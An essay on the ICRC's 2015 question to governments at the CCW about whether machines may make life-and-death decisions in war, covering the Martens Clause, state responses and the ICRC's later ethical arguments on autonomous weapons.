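# The Red Cross's 2015 Statement on Machines Making Life-and-Death Decisions in War

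## The Martens Clause and the debate on autonomous weapons up to 2014

On 13 April 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments meeting in Geneva whether it could be morally acceptable for a machine to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. The governments had come to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. A few already existed, including systems that defend ships or bases by shooting down incoming missiles and mortar rounds, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The ICRC took the key words of its question, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", from the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that dates from 1899 and is named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. Lawyers still disagree about its legal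 effect.

### The ICRC and the CCW

The ICRC grew out of a committee for the relief of wounded soldiers that the Swiss activist Henry Dunant helped to set up in 1863. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes the organisation as "mandated to uphold" international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. States gave it that mandate but kept the power to make law. The ICRC has no vote in treaty negotiations, and governments can ignore its statements without breaking any rule. It can influence them only by persuasion, which rests on its expertise, access and reputation for neutrality. In 1918 it called chemical weapons "barbaric" and appealed to governments to ban them. The appeal was one of several influences on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the weapons' use.

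The 2015 meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The CCW is a framework to which states attach protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as mines and booby traps or incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, and member states that are building autonomous weapons can block a rule on them. In 2013 the members agreed to hold a first, informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

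### Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack

Three rules of IHL come up constantly in this debate. The rule of distinction obliges attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at combatants and military objects, so states may not use a weapon that cannot make that distinction. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one into the other, so somebody has to weigh them. The rule of precautions obliges attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing the weapon and the moment with civilians in mind, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva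 Conventions, also requires states to review the legality of every new weapon.

People already disagreed in 2014 about how well a machine could follow these rules. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, told the CCW meeting that soldiers often recognise fighters by their intentions, which they read from tone of voice or body language, and that a robot could miss these cues. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she also argued that proportionality must be judged at the moment of attack, when no human would be involved, rather than when a commander sends the weapon out. If the commander's judgement at launch is enough, a short mission over an empty stretch of sea could satisfy the rule, but hardly any autonomous attack could do so if the law requires a fresh human judgement at the moment of each strike.

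### The origin and wording of the Martens Clause

The states that wrote these treaties never supposed that their rules covered everything. In 1899 delegates met at The Hague to write down the laws of land war, and they deadlocked over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to treat these civilians as irregulars whom they could execute. Smaller states, which had more reason to fear occupation, wanted them to count as lawful combatants. Martens, a professor of international law and a Russian delegate, then read out a declaration that left the dispute unresolved but placed everyone the new rules did not cover under a more general protection. The conference put it in the preamble of its convention. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) recounts that the Belgian delegate, who had objected to some of the draft articles,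 could then vote for them.

Hayashi (2008), in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity*, treats the clause as a diplomat's way out rather than as humanitarianism, arguing that it had a narrow purpose in a particular quarrel and that historians often portray Martens as a practical servant of imperial Russia. A more admiring article from Russia, *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, goes back to Martens's thesis on private property in wartime, written in his early twenties. In it, Martens argued that much of what people could once only request in the name of humanity must in a later age become something they can demand as law.

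Minai, in *The Belgian Martens Clause* (2023), sorted 1,721 passages from the minutes of the negotiations by theme. Thirty fell under attention to humanity and 47 under compromise and reconciliation. Minai notes that Britain, a great power, sided with Belgium while France and the United States stayed out of the dispute, which contradicts the usual account of large states against small ones. The counts show that delegates talked about humanity, but not why the conference adopted the clause. The motive matters to lawyers because both sides in the later argument appeal to it.

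Later treaties adopted the clause, including the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the CCW, which has a version in its preamble. The modern text, Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, applies where no treaty covers a matter. Civilians and combatants then still have the protection of international law, whose principles the article traces to custom, to "the principles of humanity" and to "the dictates of public conscience". An earlier draft had the clause in the preamble, but the negotiators of 1977 moved it into the body of the treaty. Russia later argued that the clause was obsolete because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied the complete code that the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. Ticehurst answers that those treaties restated the clause.

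Neither "the principles of humanity" nor "the dictates of public conscience" has a settled meaning. Lawyers often interpret the principles of humanity using the work of Jean Pictet, a jurist who held that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding better than killing. Ticehurst thinks this adds little, because the doctrine of military necessity already prohibits more force than a legitimate aim requires. Public conscience is even harder to interpret, since one first has to decide whose views represent it.

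### The International Court of Justice in 1996

Both phrases came before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, when the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found no treaty or customary rule that banned such weapons outright, so it turned to the general principles of IHL. Paragraph 78 names distinction and the prohibition on causing combatants unnecessary suffering as the two "cardinal" principles. The Court then called the Martens Clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". It treated the clause as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol (paragraph 84), and took it as confirmation that IHL applies to nuclear weapons (paragraph 87).

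People cite that sentence in paragraph 78 when a new weapon appears. As Ticehurst complains, it gives little guidance on how to use the clause. The clause also did not decide the case. The Court held, by seven votes to seven with the President's casting vote, that the use of nuclear weapons would generally violate IHL, but that it could not say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It also observed that, in practice, states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, not by failing to authorise them. An opponent of a new weapon can therefore cite the opinion to show that the clause is relevant to technology, but not as a precedent in which the clause outlawed a weapon.

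The judges also differed over what counts as evidence. The General Assembly had passed many resolutions condemning nuclear weapons, but the Court's majority found that several had drawn too many negative votes and abstentions to prove a customary rule. Judge Shahabuddeen, in dissent, accepted the resolutions as evidence of the public conscience. Nauru wanted the Court to also consider declarations by private associations of lawyers.

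### What legal force the clause has

On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law continues to apply where treaties do not cover a matter. Customary law arises when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. Minai attributes the narrow reading to the scholars Christopher Greenwood and Georges Abi-Saab, and Britain argued along the same lines before the ICJ. Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban does not make a weapon lawful, but held that a state is free to proceed unless a critic can point to a customary rule against the weapon. Shahabuddeen replied that the Court had treated the clause as a rule in its own right, and that it is hard to see what conduct such a rule governs if it only points to other rules.

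Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and judge, took a middle position in 2000. He regarded the clause as a diplomatic ploy that gave the small states of 1899 "half a loaf" at best, and denied that courts had ever treated humanity and conscience as sources of law. But he thought the clause still had two uses. Judges should prefer the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience when a rule of IHL is unclear. They may also accept a rule as custom on less evidence of state practice when the belief that the rule exists is strong.

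Theodor Meron reached similar conclusions in the same year but was more interested in the clause's ancestry. In *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2000), he finds the clause's spirit in a Scottish army's 1643 articles of war, which left unforeseen matters to custom and the law of nature.

Cassese was able to apply the theory as presiding judge in the Kupreškić case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The judges could not show consistent state practice against reprisals on civilians, but they used the clause to help justify declaring the prohibition customary law. In a passage that Meron quotes, they denied that humanity and conscience had become "independent sources of international law", but required recourse to them wherever a rule is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise". Hayashi reports that the finding on reprisals proved very controversial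 because some states had openly taken the opposite position. Michael Salter, another scholar, makes the more basic objection that an aid to interpretation is useless where there is no rule to interpret. There may well be no such rule for a weapon that nobody foresaw.

Salter and Shahabuddeen hold instead that humanity and public conscience are a separate source of law, from which binding rules can follow without treaty or custom. Shahabuddeen cites the Belgian vote of 1899, arguing that Belgium gave way because the delegates understood the clause to supply the protection that the disputed articles lacked. Greenwood replies that public conscience is too vague to support a rule of law and that few states have accepted the idea.

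Ticehurst sympathises with the wider reading for a political reason. Treaties and custom both depend on consent, and the United States told the ICJ that no custom could arise against the objection of the nuclear powers, whose interests were most affected. On that view, the states that own a weapon can block its prohibition indefinitely, whereas an appeal to public conscience gives everyone else a say. This is a good argument for wanting the clause to be a source of law, but it does not show that states ever agreed to make it one.

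The ICRC itself has been careful about the Martens Clause. It left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary IHL as not "developed in sufficient detail". Paulina Rob, in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* (2025), attributes this to the disagreement over what the clause means. In 2018 the ICRC still said it was open to debate whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or an ethical guideline. The clause is therefore a weak basis for declaring a weapon illegal, but an adequate one for asking governments whether they find a weapon acceptable.

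### The meetings of March and May 2014

The ICRC had taken part in discussions of autonomous weapons since 2011. From 26 to 28 March 2014 it held its own meeting in Geneva, with representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. For the meeting, it defined autonomous weapon systems by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, so the discussion covered weapons already in use as well as hypothetical ones.

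The ICRC reported the results to governments on 13 May, the opening day of the first CCW meeting on the subject. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the participants had no doubt that IHL governs these weapons. They thought that programming a machine to make the judgements required by distinction, proportionality and precautions was impossible with the technology of the time and unlikely to become possible in the foreseeable future. Some considered existing law sufficient, while others wanted a ban or a new rule requiring "meaningful human control". Some also argued that how people are killed matters even when the target is lawful, and that respect for human dignity requires a person to make the decision.

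The ICRC then put six questions of its own to the governments:

1. What should the discussions cover? The ICRC wanted to include weapons built with current technology and to leave out those whose critical functions a person operates remotely.
2. What is meaningful human control? Most people seemed to accept that humans must keep some control, but nobody had settled how much, or whether the amount should vary with the circumstances.
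3. What can states learn from existing weapons? The ICRC suggested that they share their legal reviews of systems that already select and attack targets.
4. What does growing autonomy mean for compliance with IHL? A weapon with more freedom may be less predictable, and testing cannot easily show that an unpredictable weapon will stay within the law.
5. Are such weapons necessary? If a remotely operated weapon can do the same job, perhaps not.
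6. Are they ethically and morally acceptable?

The ICRC called the sixth "perhaps the fundamental question" and explained it as one of compatibility with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It did not answer the question, but it reported "a sense of deep discomfort" with "any weapon system that places the use of force beyond human control", without saying who felt it or citing any survey. Kathleen Lawand, an ICRC lawyer, used the same phrase that month about "allowing machines to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield", in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a separate text for the public. The ICRC had thus raised the moral question of April 2015 eleven months earlier, in nearly the same words. The May statement did not name the Martens Clause, but the ICRC spoke about the clause's relevance later in the meeting, and Docherty thanked it for doing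 so.

Campaigners were more willing to draw a conclusion. Thomas Nash of the British organisation Article 36 argued that the principles of humanity require deliberate moral reasoning by a human being about each individual attack. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Nash (2014) called for a prohibition on weapons that do not allow such reasoning.

Most governments were still working out their positions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition of organisations seeking a ban, reported that no government openly said it was developing fully autonomous weapons or vigorously defended them, although the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke about their desirability. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, also by disarmament campaigners, found an emerging consensus on meaningful human control. The chair's report was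 more cautious, recording that many delegations had said the concept could be useful. In November 2014 the CCW's members agreed to meet again the following April.

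## April 2015: what the ICRC said and how governments answered

Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which ran from 13 to 17 April 2015. The meeting was informal, with a mandate to discuss the subject but not to negotiate rules. The ICRC spoke in the opening debate on the first day. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists the speech under Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit.

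### What the ICRC asked governments to do

In the speech, published as *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC first told governments that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". It wanted states to consider the legal and ethical issues before they developed or deployed the weapons any further, and said its thinking was still changing as it learned more about the technology and its military purposes. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had already called for a moratorium in 2013, and *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) names six campaign groups that called for a prohibition at the April meeting.

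The ICRC then proposed limiting the discussion, as in 2014, to weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention". Selecting means searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking a target, and attacking means intercepting, neutralising, damaging or destroying it, or otherwise using force against it. The ICRC focused on these critical functions because they matter most to decisions about targets, and therefore to distinction, proportionality and precautions.

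Some warships have a rapid-firing gun, known as a close-in weapon system, that defends them against missiles. A sailor switches the gun to automatic mode. When the radar picks up an incoming object and the computer matches its speed and course to those of a missile, the gun fires. Nobody chose the specific target or approved the shot, so the gun is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, even if the sailor is watching and can stop it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts these guns among the autonomous weapons already in use.

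A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a pilot on the ground finds the target on a screen and fires the missile, even if the drone can hold its course and fly home by itself. Weapons that only navigate by themselves, or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, are also outside it. Some sentry guns can identify targets by themselves, and would meet the definition if they could also attack without a person's authorisation. As far as the ICRC knew in 2018, every sentry gun in service still needed a person to authorise the attack remotely.

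The phrase "without human intervention" was imprecise, since somebody has to switch the weapon on. In 2025 the ICRC explained that it meant what happens after activation, when sensor data matching a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, triggers the use of force. Even a landmine is an autonomous weapon by that test, because the definition depends on who or what selects and attacks the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

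Many governments had a much narrower category of weapons in mind. Britain told the meeting that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist", though it acknowledged that a few of its defensive systems had automatic modes. Germany also thought it was generally agreed that the weapons did not exist. The difference in definition mattered because a government that regards the whole subject as futuristic has little reason to agree to rules soon and no current practice to report.

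The ICRC therefore advised studying existing and emerging weapons instead of distant scenarios. It said most existing systems operated autonomously only in certain modes and for short periods. Their tasks, targets and circumstances of use were narrow, and a human operator usually watched them in real time. Future systems might move over wider areas and choose targets more freely. The ICRC again asked states that had such weapons to share their legal reviews and the limits they placed on use.

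The ICRC also found broad agreement among states that humans must keep control over the critical functions, and asked them to settle what makes that control "meaningful or adequate". They would have to decide which controls are necessary, in which situations and at which stage: when people program the weapon, when they deploy it, or when it selects and attacks a target. If careful programming is enough, a weapon could search for targets for days with nobody watching, but if the law requires control at the moment of attack, a sailor would have to supervise even the ship's gun when it fires.

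The ICRC expressed "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply with the law "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". An empty sea with a missile approaching is such an environment, unlike a town. The ICRC based these doubts on "current and foreseeable technology", so better technology could in principle remove them. Finally, it reminded states of their duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and recommended its own guide to doing so.

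### The moral question

The ICRC raised the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience only at the end. It repeated its 2014 phrase "sense of deep discomfort" and asked delegations whether they could morally accept a machine making life-and-death decisions in battle without human intervention, "and if so under what circumstances".

The published text has a shorter title, "Is it morally acceptable for a machine to make life and death decisions?", which can be answered with a yes or a no. In answering the full question, a government could accept some weapons and reject others. It could consistently approve of a gun that shoots down missiles and object to a machine that targets soldiers. The ICRC had hinted at this difference earlier in the speech, when it said that ethical questions arise "notably when force is used autonomously against human targets".

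The key words come from the Martens Clause, but the ICRC did not name the clause or say that autonomous weapons violate it. It spoke of "concerns" under the two principles and asked whether the weapons were acceptable, not whether they were lawful. Because this question was kept separate from the legal doubts, engineers could not resolve it, since a more accurate sensor does not settle whether a machine should be deciding at all. The separation also allowed governments to call the weapons unacceptable without admitting that any weapon was illegal.

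Some speakers objected to the idea that machines decide anything. Israel told the meeting that the weapons "will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", because they operate as humans have designed and programmed them. The campaign group Article 36 (2015) agreed that machines do not make "legal judgements", but concluded that humans must therefore apply the law themselves. Ten years later the ICRC itself wrote that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

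If that is right, the 2015 question was worded inaccurately, but the problem remains. The ICRC (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. One can therefore drop the reference to machines deciding and ask whether it is acceptable for a person to release a weapon without knowing whom it will kill.

### The governments' answers

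Ninety countries took part in the week's meeting. The fullest account of it is *Report on Activities* (2015) by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She worked from published statements and from notes that campaigners took in the room, so the exact wording of some remarks is uncertain.

Several governments answered no to the moral question. Chile called it unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies, Cuba called it "completely unethical", and Zambia said that delegating such decisions to machines would be against human rights. Germany would not accept an autonomous system making the decision alone "without any possibility for a human intervention", a condition that would allow a ship's gun that a sailor can interrupt. Ireland came closest to the ICRC's wording, suggesting that the decisive questions might be whether the weapons are acceptable under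 the principles of humanity, "and if so, under what conditions".

Israel asked for "an open mind" and argued that prudent use of the weapons might improve compliance with IHL. The U.S. Delegation (2015) argued that moral questions make sense only for a particular weapon used in a particular way and context, so it gave no general answer. It added that autonomous functions might sometimes be preferable to existing weapons. American policy at the time let forces use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets without higher-level approval. In practice this was close to the distinction the ICRC had hinted at, but it was a policy that senior officials could waive.

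Few of the governments with moral objections wanted a ban. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their calls for one, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine supported it for the first time. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, yet none supported new law. The United States and Israel explicitly kept the option of acquiring them, although no state said it was pursuing them.

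The ICRC's practical requests also made little progress. More than half of the 32 states in the opening debate expressed interest in meaningful human control, but France found the concept "too vague" and India said its doubts had "deepened". Switzerland considered it an ethical matter, not a legal one. The United States preferred to speak of human judgement, which people would exercise throughout a weapon's development, acquisition and use. Germany and Sweden wanted governments to share more information, but China, India and Russia thought it premature to focus on transparency. India feared that talking only about transparency would legitimise the weapons, and Russia doubted that developers would give up commercial secrets.

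### Can the Martens Clause forbid a weapon?

On 15 April, the Greek delegation asked what the legal basis for prohibiting autonomous weapons would be if they could comply fully with IHL. The delegation was uncomfortable with delegating life and death decisions to machines, but the only legal principle it could think of that might express this concern was the Martens Clause. It asked whether such a general principle could lead states to write new binding rules, and answered, "We have our doubts." Those doubts were about using the clause as a basis for a future treaty, which is a more modest role than outlawing a weapon by itself.

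The U.S. Delegation addressed the more ambitious claim the next day. It called the clause "germane" to the issue but denied that it makes autonomous weapons illegal as a category. It argued that the clause is not a rule "that prohibits any particular weapon", let alone one that does not yet exist. On this reading, the clause only recognises that the customary principles of IHL apply where no specific rule does. Britain had defended the same narrow reading before the International Court of Justice. In general, a weapon needs no rule authorising it and is unlawful only if a rule prohibits it. Since states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, nobody could say that customary law prohibited one.

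Parts of this argument are weak. A rule can forbid weapons without naming them, and the American reviewers themselves reject any weapon that is inherently indiscriminate. It is also normal to judge weapons that do not exist yet, since the duty in Article 36 begins with the "study" of a new weapon. The point about definitions is stronger, because if the clause outlawed everything the ICRC's definition covers, it would outlaw the ship's anti-missile gun, which the ICRC did not condemn.

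The Americans did call the clause's principles of humanity and public conscience a "relevant and important paradigm" for moral discussion, and accepted that they might in time point to emerging norms and customs. But they agreed with Switzerland that delegates should keep legal and ethical issues separate to avoid getting lost in hypotheticals.

According to Wareham, Russia also called the clause "an integral part of customary international law" on 16 April and said that it provides "a very significant barrier" to limiting the development of the weapons. Taken literally, this means the clause is an obstacle to restrictions. Russia probably meant that the clause is a barrier to the weapons, since in the same intervention it called losing control over them unacceptable. Either way, Russia was treating the clause as current law, though it had once called it obsolete.

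Human Rights Watch thought the clause highly relevant because ethical considerations mattered far more than IHL. It recalled that military lawyers had also called bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise before states adopted them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2015), a campaigning body of scientists and scholars, said that a ban "would honor" the clause by following its guidance "in developing new law". Neither argument requires the clause itself to be a prohibition, so the American objection does not apply to them. In 2018 Human Rights Watch made the stronger claim that fully autonomous weapons would contravene both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, but it still asked states to adopt a ban.

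In 2018 the ICRC wrote that the clause prevents anyone from assuming that a weapon is permitted merely because no treaty explicitly prohibits it, and is in this sense "a safety net for humanity". This position overlaps with the American one. The United States holds that a weapon's lawfulness depends on whether it is prohibited, but it also accepts that customary law applies where no treaty covers the issue, so it does not claim that a weapon is lawful just because no treaty mentions it.

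The United States and the ICRC can differ only over a weapon that neither treaty nor custom forbids, the case Greece had imagined. The United States considers such a weapon lawful. The ICRC gave no definite answer, because it left open whether the Martens Clause is binding. If the clause is binding, a machine could comply with every other rule of IHL and still be illegal because it offends humanity or the public conscience. If the clause is only an ethical guideline, the machine is lawful until states agree to prohibit it, and the clause gives them a reason to do so.

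The ICRC's reading therefore removes a presumption in favour of new weapons but does not supply a prohibition, so it does not refute the American argument. The ICRC's historical examples do not refute it either. The ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity" when it campaigned against blinding lasers, and states banned them in a 1995 protocol to the CCW. Moral revulsion at anti-personnel mines likewise contributed to the treaty that banned them in 1997. These cases are good evidence that humanity and public conscience can move governments to make law, but not that either can make a weapon illegal on its own.

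### National reviews and the end of the meeting

The status of the clause also affects what a national legal review can achieve. The U.S. Delegation described three grounds on which American reviewers reject a weapon: its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, it is inherently indiscriminate, or it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. The guide that the ICRC recommended in its speech has sections on treaties and custom, but also one on prohibitions or restrictions based on the Martens Clause. As The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* explains, the ICRC holds that a weapon not covered by treaty law needs to be considered in light of the clause. A reviewer who applies only the three American tests can therefore approve a weapon without considering the moral question that the guide requires reviewers to confront.

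Several governments nevertheless favoured focusing on weapons reviews. The United States proposed that states agree in November on a document, perhaps a set of best practices, describing how to review any new weapon. It presented this as an interim step that would not endorse autonomous weapons or replace further talks. Britain doubted the value of additional guidelines or legislation. Two of the invited legal experts, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, argued that existing IHL was sufficient and that states should concentrate on reviews.

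Lawand, who sat on the same panel, replied that national reviews alone could not settle so many issues, because states might apply the law inconsistently. Brazil shared this worry and asked whether countries, or even armies within one country, would end up with different standards. China asked why states had needed the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both later than the 1977 Protocol that contains Article 36, if that article already required reviews. In its closing statement on 17 April, the ICRC welcomed the attention to reviews but said that they were "not a substitute" for considering, at the international level, how to address the legal and ethical limits to autonomy in weapons.

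The meeting produced no rules and no agreed conclusions. Biontino wrote a report in a personal capacity. Morley quotes its draft as recording a general understanding that "the debate needs further deepening". At least a dozen states wanted to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), the CCW's members instead agreed in November to hold a third meeting of experts in April 2016. A week after that third meeting, Lawand told an audience in London that the ICRC was still not calling for a ban. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), Lawand asked states for more openness about their new weapons, much as the ICRC had a year earlier.

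## 2016 to 2018: the ICRC works out its ethical case

At the third CCW meeting of experts, on 11 April 2016, the ICRC came closer to answering the question in the title of its 2015 speech, whether machines may make life-and-death decisions. It titled its new statement with the claim that "decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility". The ICRC told governments that, whether or not autonomous weapons are lawful, "humanity may very well insist" that humans continue to take these decisions. That was a prediction about what people would demand, and the ICRC itself asked for less. It wanted states to set limits on autonomy, and it asked the CCW's members to agree in December to work out where those limits should lie.

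A longer paper of the same date, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), returned to the three stages of control that the ICRC had distinguished in 2015: programming, deployment and operation. Humans clearly have control in the first two, so the ICRC asked whether this could make up for having little or none in the third. It left that question open, but it disagreed with Israel's objection that machines decide nothing. It wrote that machines "can and do effectively take decisions" that humans have delegated to them through software, and that they need no consciousness to do so.

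The ICRC thought armies could control existing missile-defence weapons because their use was narrowly limited, as it had described in 2015. Other weapons already had more autonomy. Some torpedoes wait underwater for long periods and then attack by themselves, and they are difficult to deactivate because it is hard to communicate with a submerged weapon.

The paper names three ways forward: better national weapons reviews, a definition of the problematic weapons, and an agreed standard of human control. The ICRC preferred the standard of human control, with better reviews alongside it. With this approach, governments could start work without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

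The CCW's members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which met in November 2017. On 28 and 29 August 2017, the ICRC brought 14 outside experts, including roboticists, philosophers and Mary Wareham, to Geneva to discuss ethics. It published a report on 3 April 2018 with its own conclusions, which the experts did not necessarily share. The ICRC again wrote of a "sense of deep discomfort" about force beyond human control, citing its April 2015 speech for the phrase, and this time it also reviewed opinion surveys.

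The report gives less weight to objections based on technical shortcomings, because technology is hard to predict. The objection that machines cannot tell farmers from fighters, for example, no longer holds once they can. The ICRC was looking for reasons that would apply even to a machine that worked perfectly, and it found them in human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility.

### Human agency

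Someone who fires a remote-controlled weapon chooses a specific target, such as the armoured vehicle at the corner of that street, and attacks it now. The user of an autonomous weapon describes a type of vehicle and sets an area to search and a period of time, and the weapon attacks whatever matches. The user therefore intends a certain kind of attack, but not any particular one. The ICRC compares this to laying a landmine, since the person who lays it knows where it is but not who will step on it or when.

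The problem depends on how much can change without the user's knowledge, so a weapon that loiters for two days is worse than one that flies for ten minutes. Delay alone does not cause it. A cruise missile may take a long time to arrive, but somebody picked the place it will hit. The ICRC concluded that the user's intention must have a "sufficiently direct and close connection" to the consequences of each attack, and that it is not enough for humans to have built the weapon and switched it on.

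Some of the experts thought it was hard to identify a point at which the decision passes from human to machine. They preferred to require a minimum of human control, which might include supervision, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on its targets, area and running time. On this view, the agency argument supports restricting autonomous weapons more than banning them completely.

The best objection is that a more precise weapon may save lives. If a machine hits fewer civilians than a soldier would, requiring a human decision means more civilians die. The ICRC replies that precision depends on how an army uses a weapon, and that a precise strike based on wrong information still kills the wrong people. It adds that people made similar promises about armed drones, and that claims of reduced risk remain contentious without supporting evidence. Advocates also say autonomous weapons keep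 soldiers out of danger, but remote-controlled weapons do that too, except where people react too slowly, as in missile defence.

This is a fair reply to a prediction, but it would be inadequate against good data. If trials showed that an autonomous weapon halved civilian deaths, the ICRC would have to explain how many lives a human decision is worth, and its report gives no way to work that out.

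### Human dignity

According to the dignity argument, it matters how someone is killed as well as whether they are killed. This applies to soldiers who are lawful targets as well as to civilians. Christof Heyns told the CCW in April 2016 that letting machines determine when to use force reduces people to objects, "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", because nobody considers whether there is another way out. Past campaigns against weapons concerned their effects on the body. Under the dignity argument, if a machine killed one soldier and a person killed another, only the first would have suffered this additional wrong, even if their wounds were identical.

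The United States had objected in 2015 that war violates human dignity whatever the weapon. An artillery crew may shell soldiers it never sees, and few people would say the crew deliberated about each of them. *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), an article in *Security Studies*, lists related criticisms: the victim may not care whether a human or a machine fired, human soldiers often fall short of the standard demanded of machines, and the concept of dignity is vague.

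One answer to the American objection is that IHL already distinguishes between ways of killing a lawful target, since it prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. That rule would be harder to explain if every death in war were equally undignified. But it shows only that the manner of death can matter, not that the absence of a human decision matters in the same way.

Canada objected in 2015 that the people whom better weapons would save have dignity too. The ICRC answers that claims about saving civilians depend on the circumstances, while the loss of dignity is a concern everywhere. This answer is weak because a harm that occurs in every case is not necessarily worse than one that occurs in some, and a civilian who dies because an army chose the less accurate weapon has lost more than dignity. The dignity argument is more convincing when a human and a machine would do equally well.

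In a 2017 survey, Ilse Verdiesen of Delft University of Technology, one of the round table's experts, tested roughly that case. The ICRC reports that Verdiesen asked members of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry about autonomous weapons and human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. A lack of respect for human dignity was among the main objections to the autonomous weapons, and the military and public groups were about equally concerned. This suggests that some people inside armed forces share the concern with campaigners, although a widely held intuition can still be mistaken.

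### Moral responsibility

The ICRC accepted in 2016 that "there might not be an accountability gap" in law for autonomous weapons as long as a human decides to deploy them. A commander who sent a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a populated area would be criminally liable, and so might one who recklessly used a weapon without being able to predict its effects. The state would be responsible too. Individual liability is harder to establish if everybody took care and the weapon still killed civilians, because perhaps no individual had the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires.

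In 2018 the ICRC argued that moral responsibility requires a reason for the killing as well as someone to blame. After an autonomous attack, investigators could explain that a man died because he matched the target description, but perhaps nobody could justify killing him at that moment. A soldier in the same position could have held fire, even against a lawful target, if the attack seemed wrong in the circumstances, whereas the machine attacks whenever it finds a match.

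Marcus Schulzke, whom *Algorithmic Aversion* cites, points out that armies already share responsibility. Civilian and military leaders constrain what soldiers do, and could likewise be held responsible for failing to prevent harm by machines. An officer might also have a good reason for launching the weapon, for example that only enemy tanks were in the valley at the time. The ICRC's reasoning implies that this justifies the mission but not the individual attack. That seems right if the weapon searches for a day, during which refugees could enter the valley, but pedantic if it searches for five minutes. Like the agency argument, the responsibility argument mostly supports limiting how long and over what area a weapon can search.

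Assigning a human supervisor may not solve the problem either. The report describes "automation bias", in which people trust a machine too much, and a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility onto the machine. The supervisor may also be unable to stop a very fast weapon before it makes its first mistake.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC considered the type of target perhaps the most important circumstance in judging an autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile kills nobody, so it violates nobody's dignity, and a sailor firing it would have had nobody to spare. When the target is a person, all three concerns apply. People are also harder to define as targets in software. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight stops being a lawful target, which can happen within seconds, and the ICRC thought it "highly doubtful" that anyone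 could program a weapon to identify enemy combatants.

The ICRC concluded that the ethical concerns "perhaps" ruled out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether, but it did not call for a prohibition until 2021.

Weapons aimed at objects can also kill people, because tanks have crews. The ICRC acknowledged this and said the danger to people might justify limits on those weapons as well. But if it is undignified for a machine to select an infantryman, it is hard to see why it may select a tank with four people inside. A tank is easier to recognise, and its crew is less likely to surrender unnoticed, but these are largely technical reasons, and the ICRC wanted reasons that did not depend on technology.

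### Opinion polls and the public conscience

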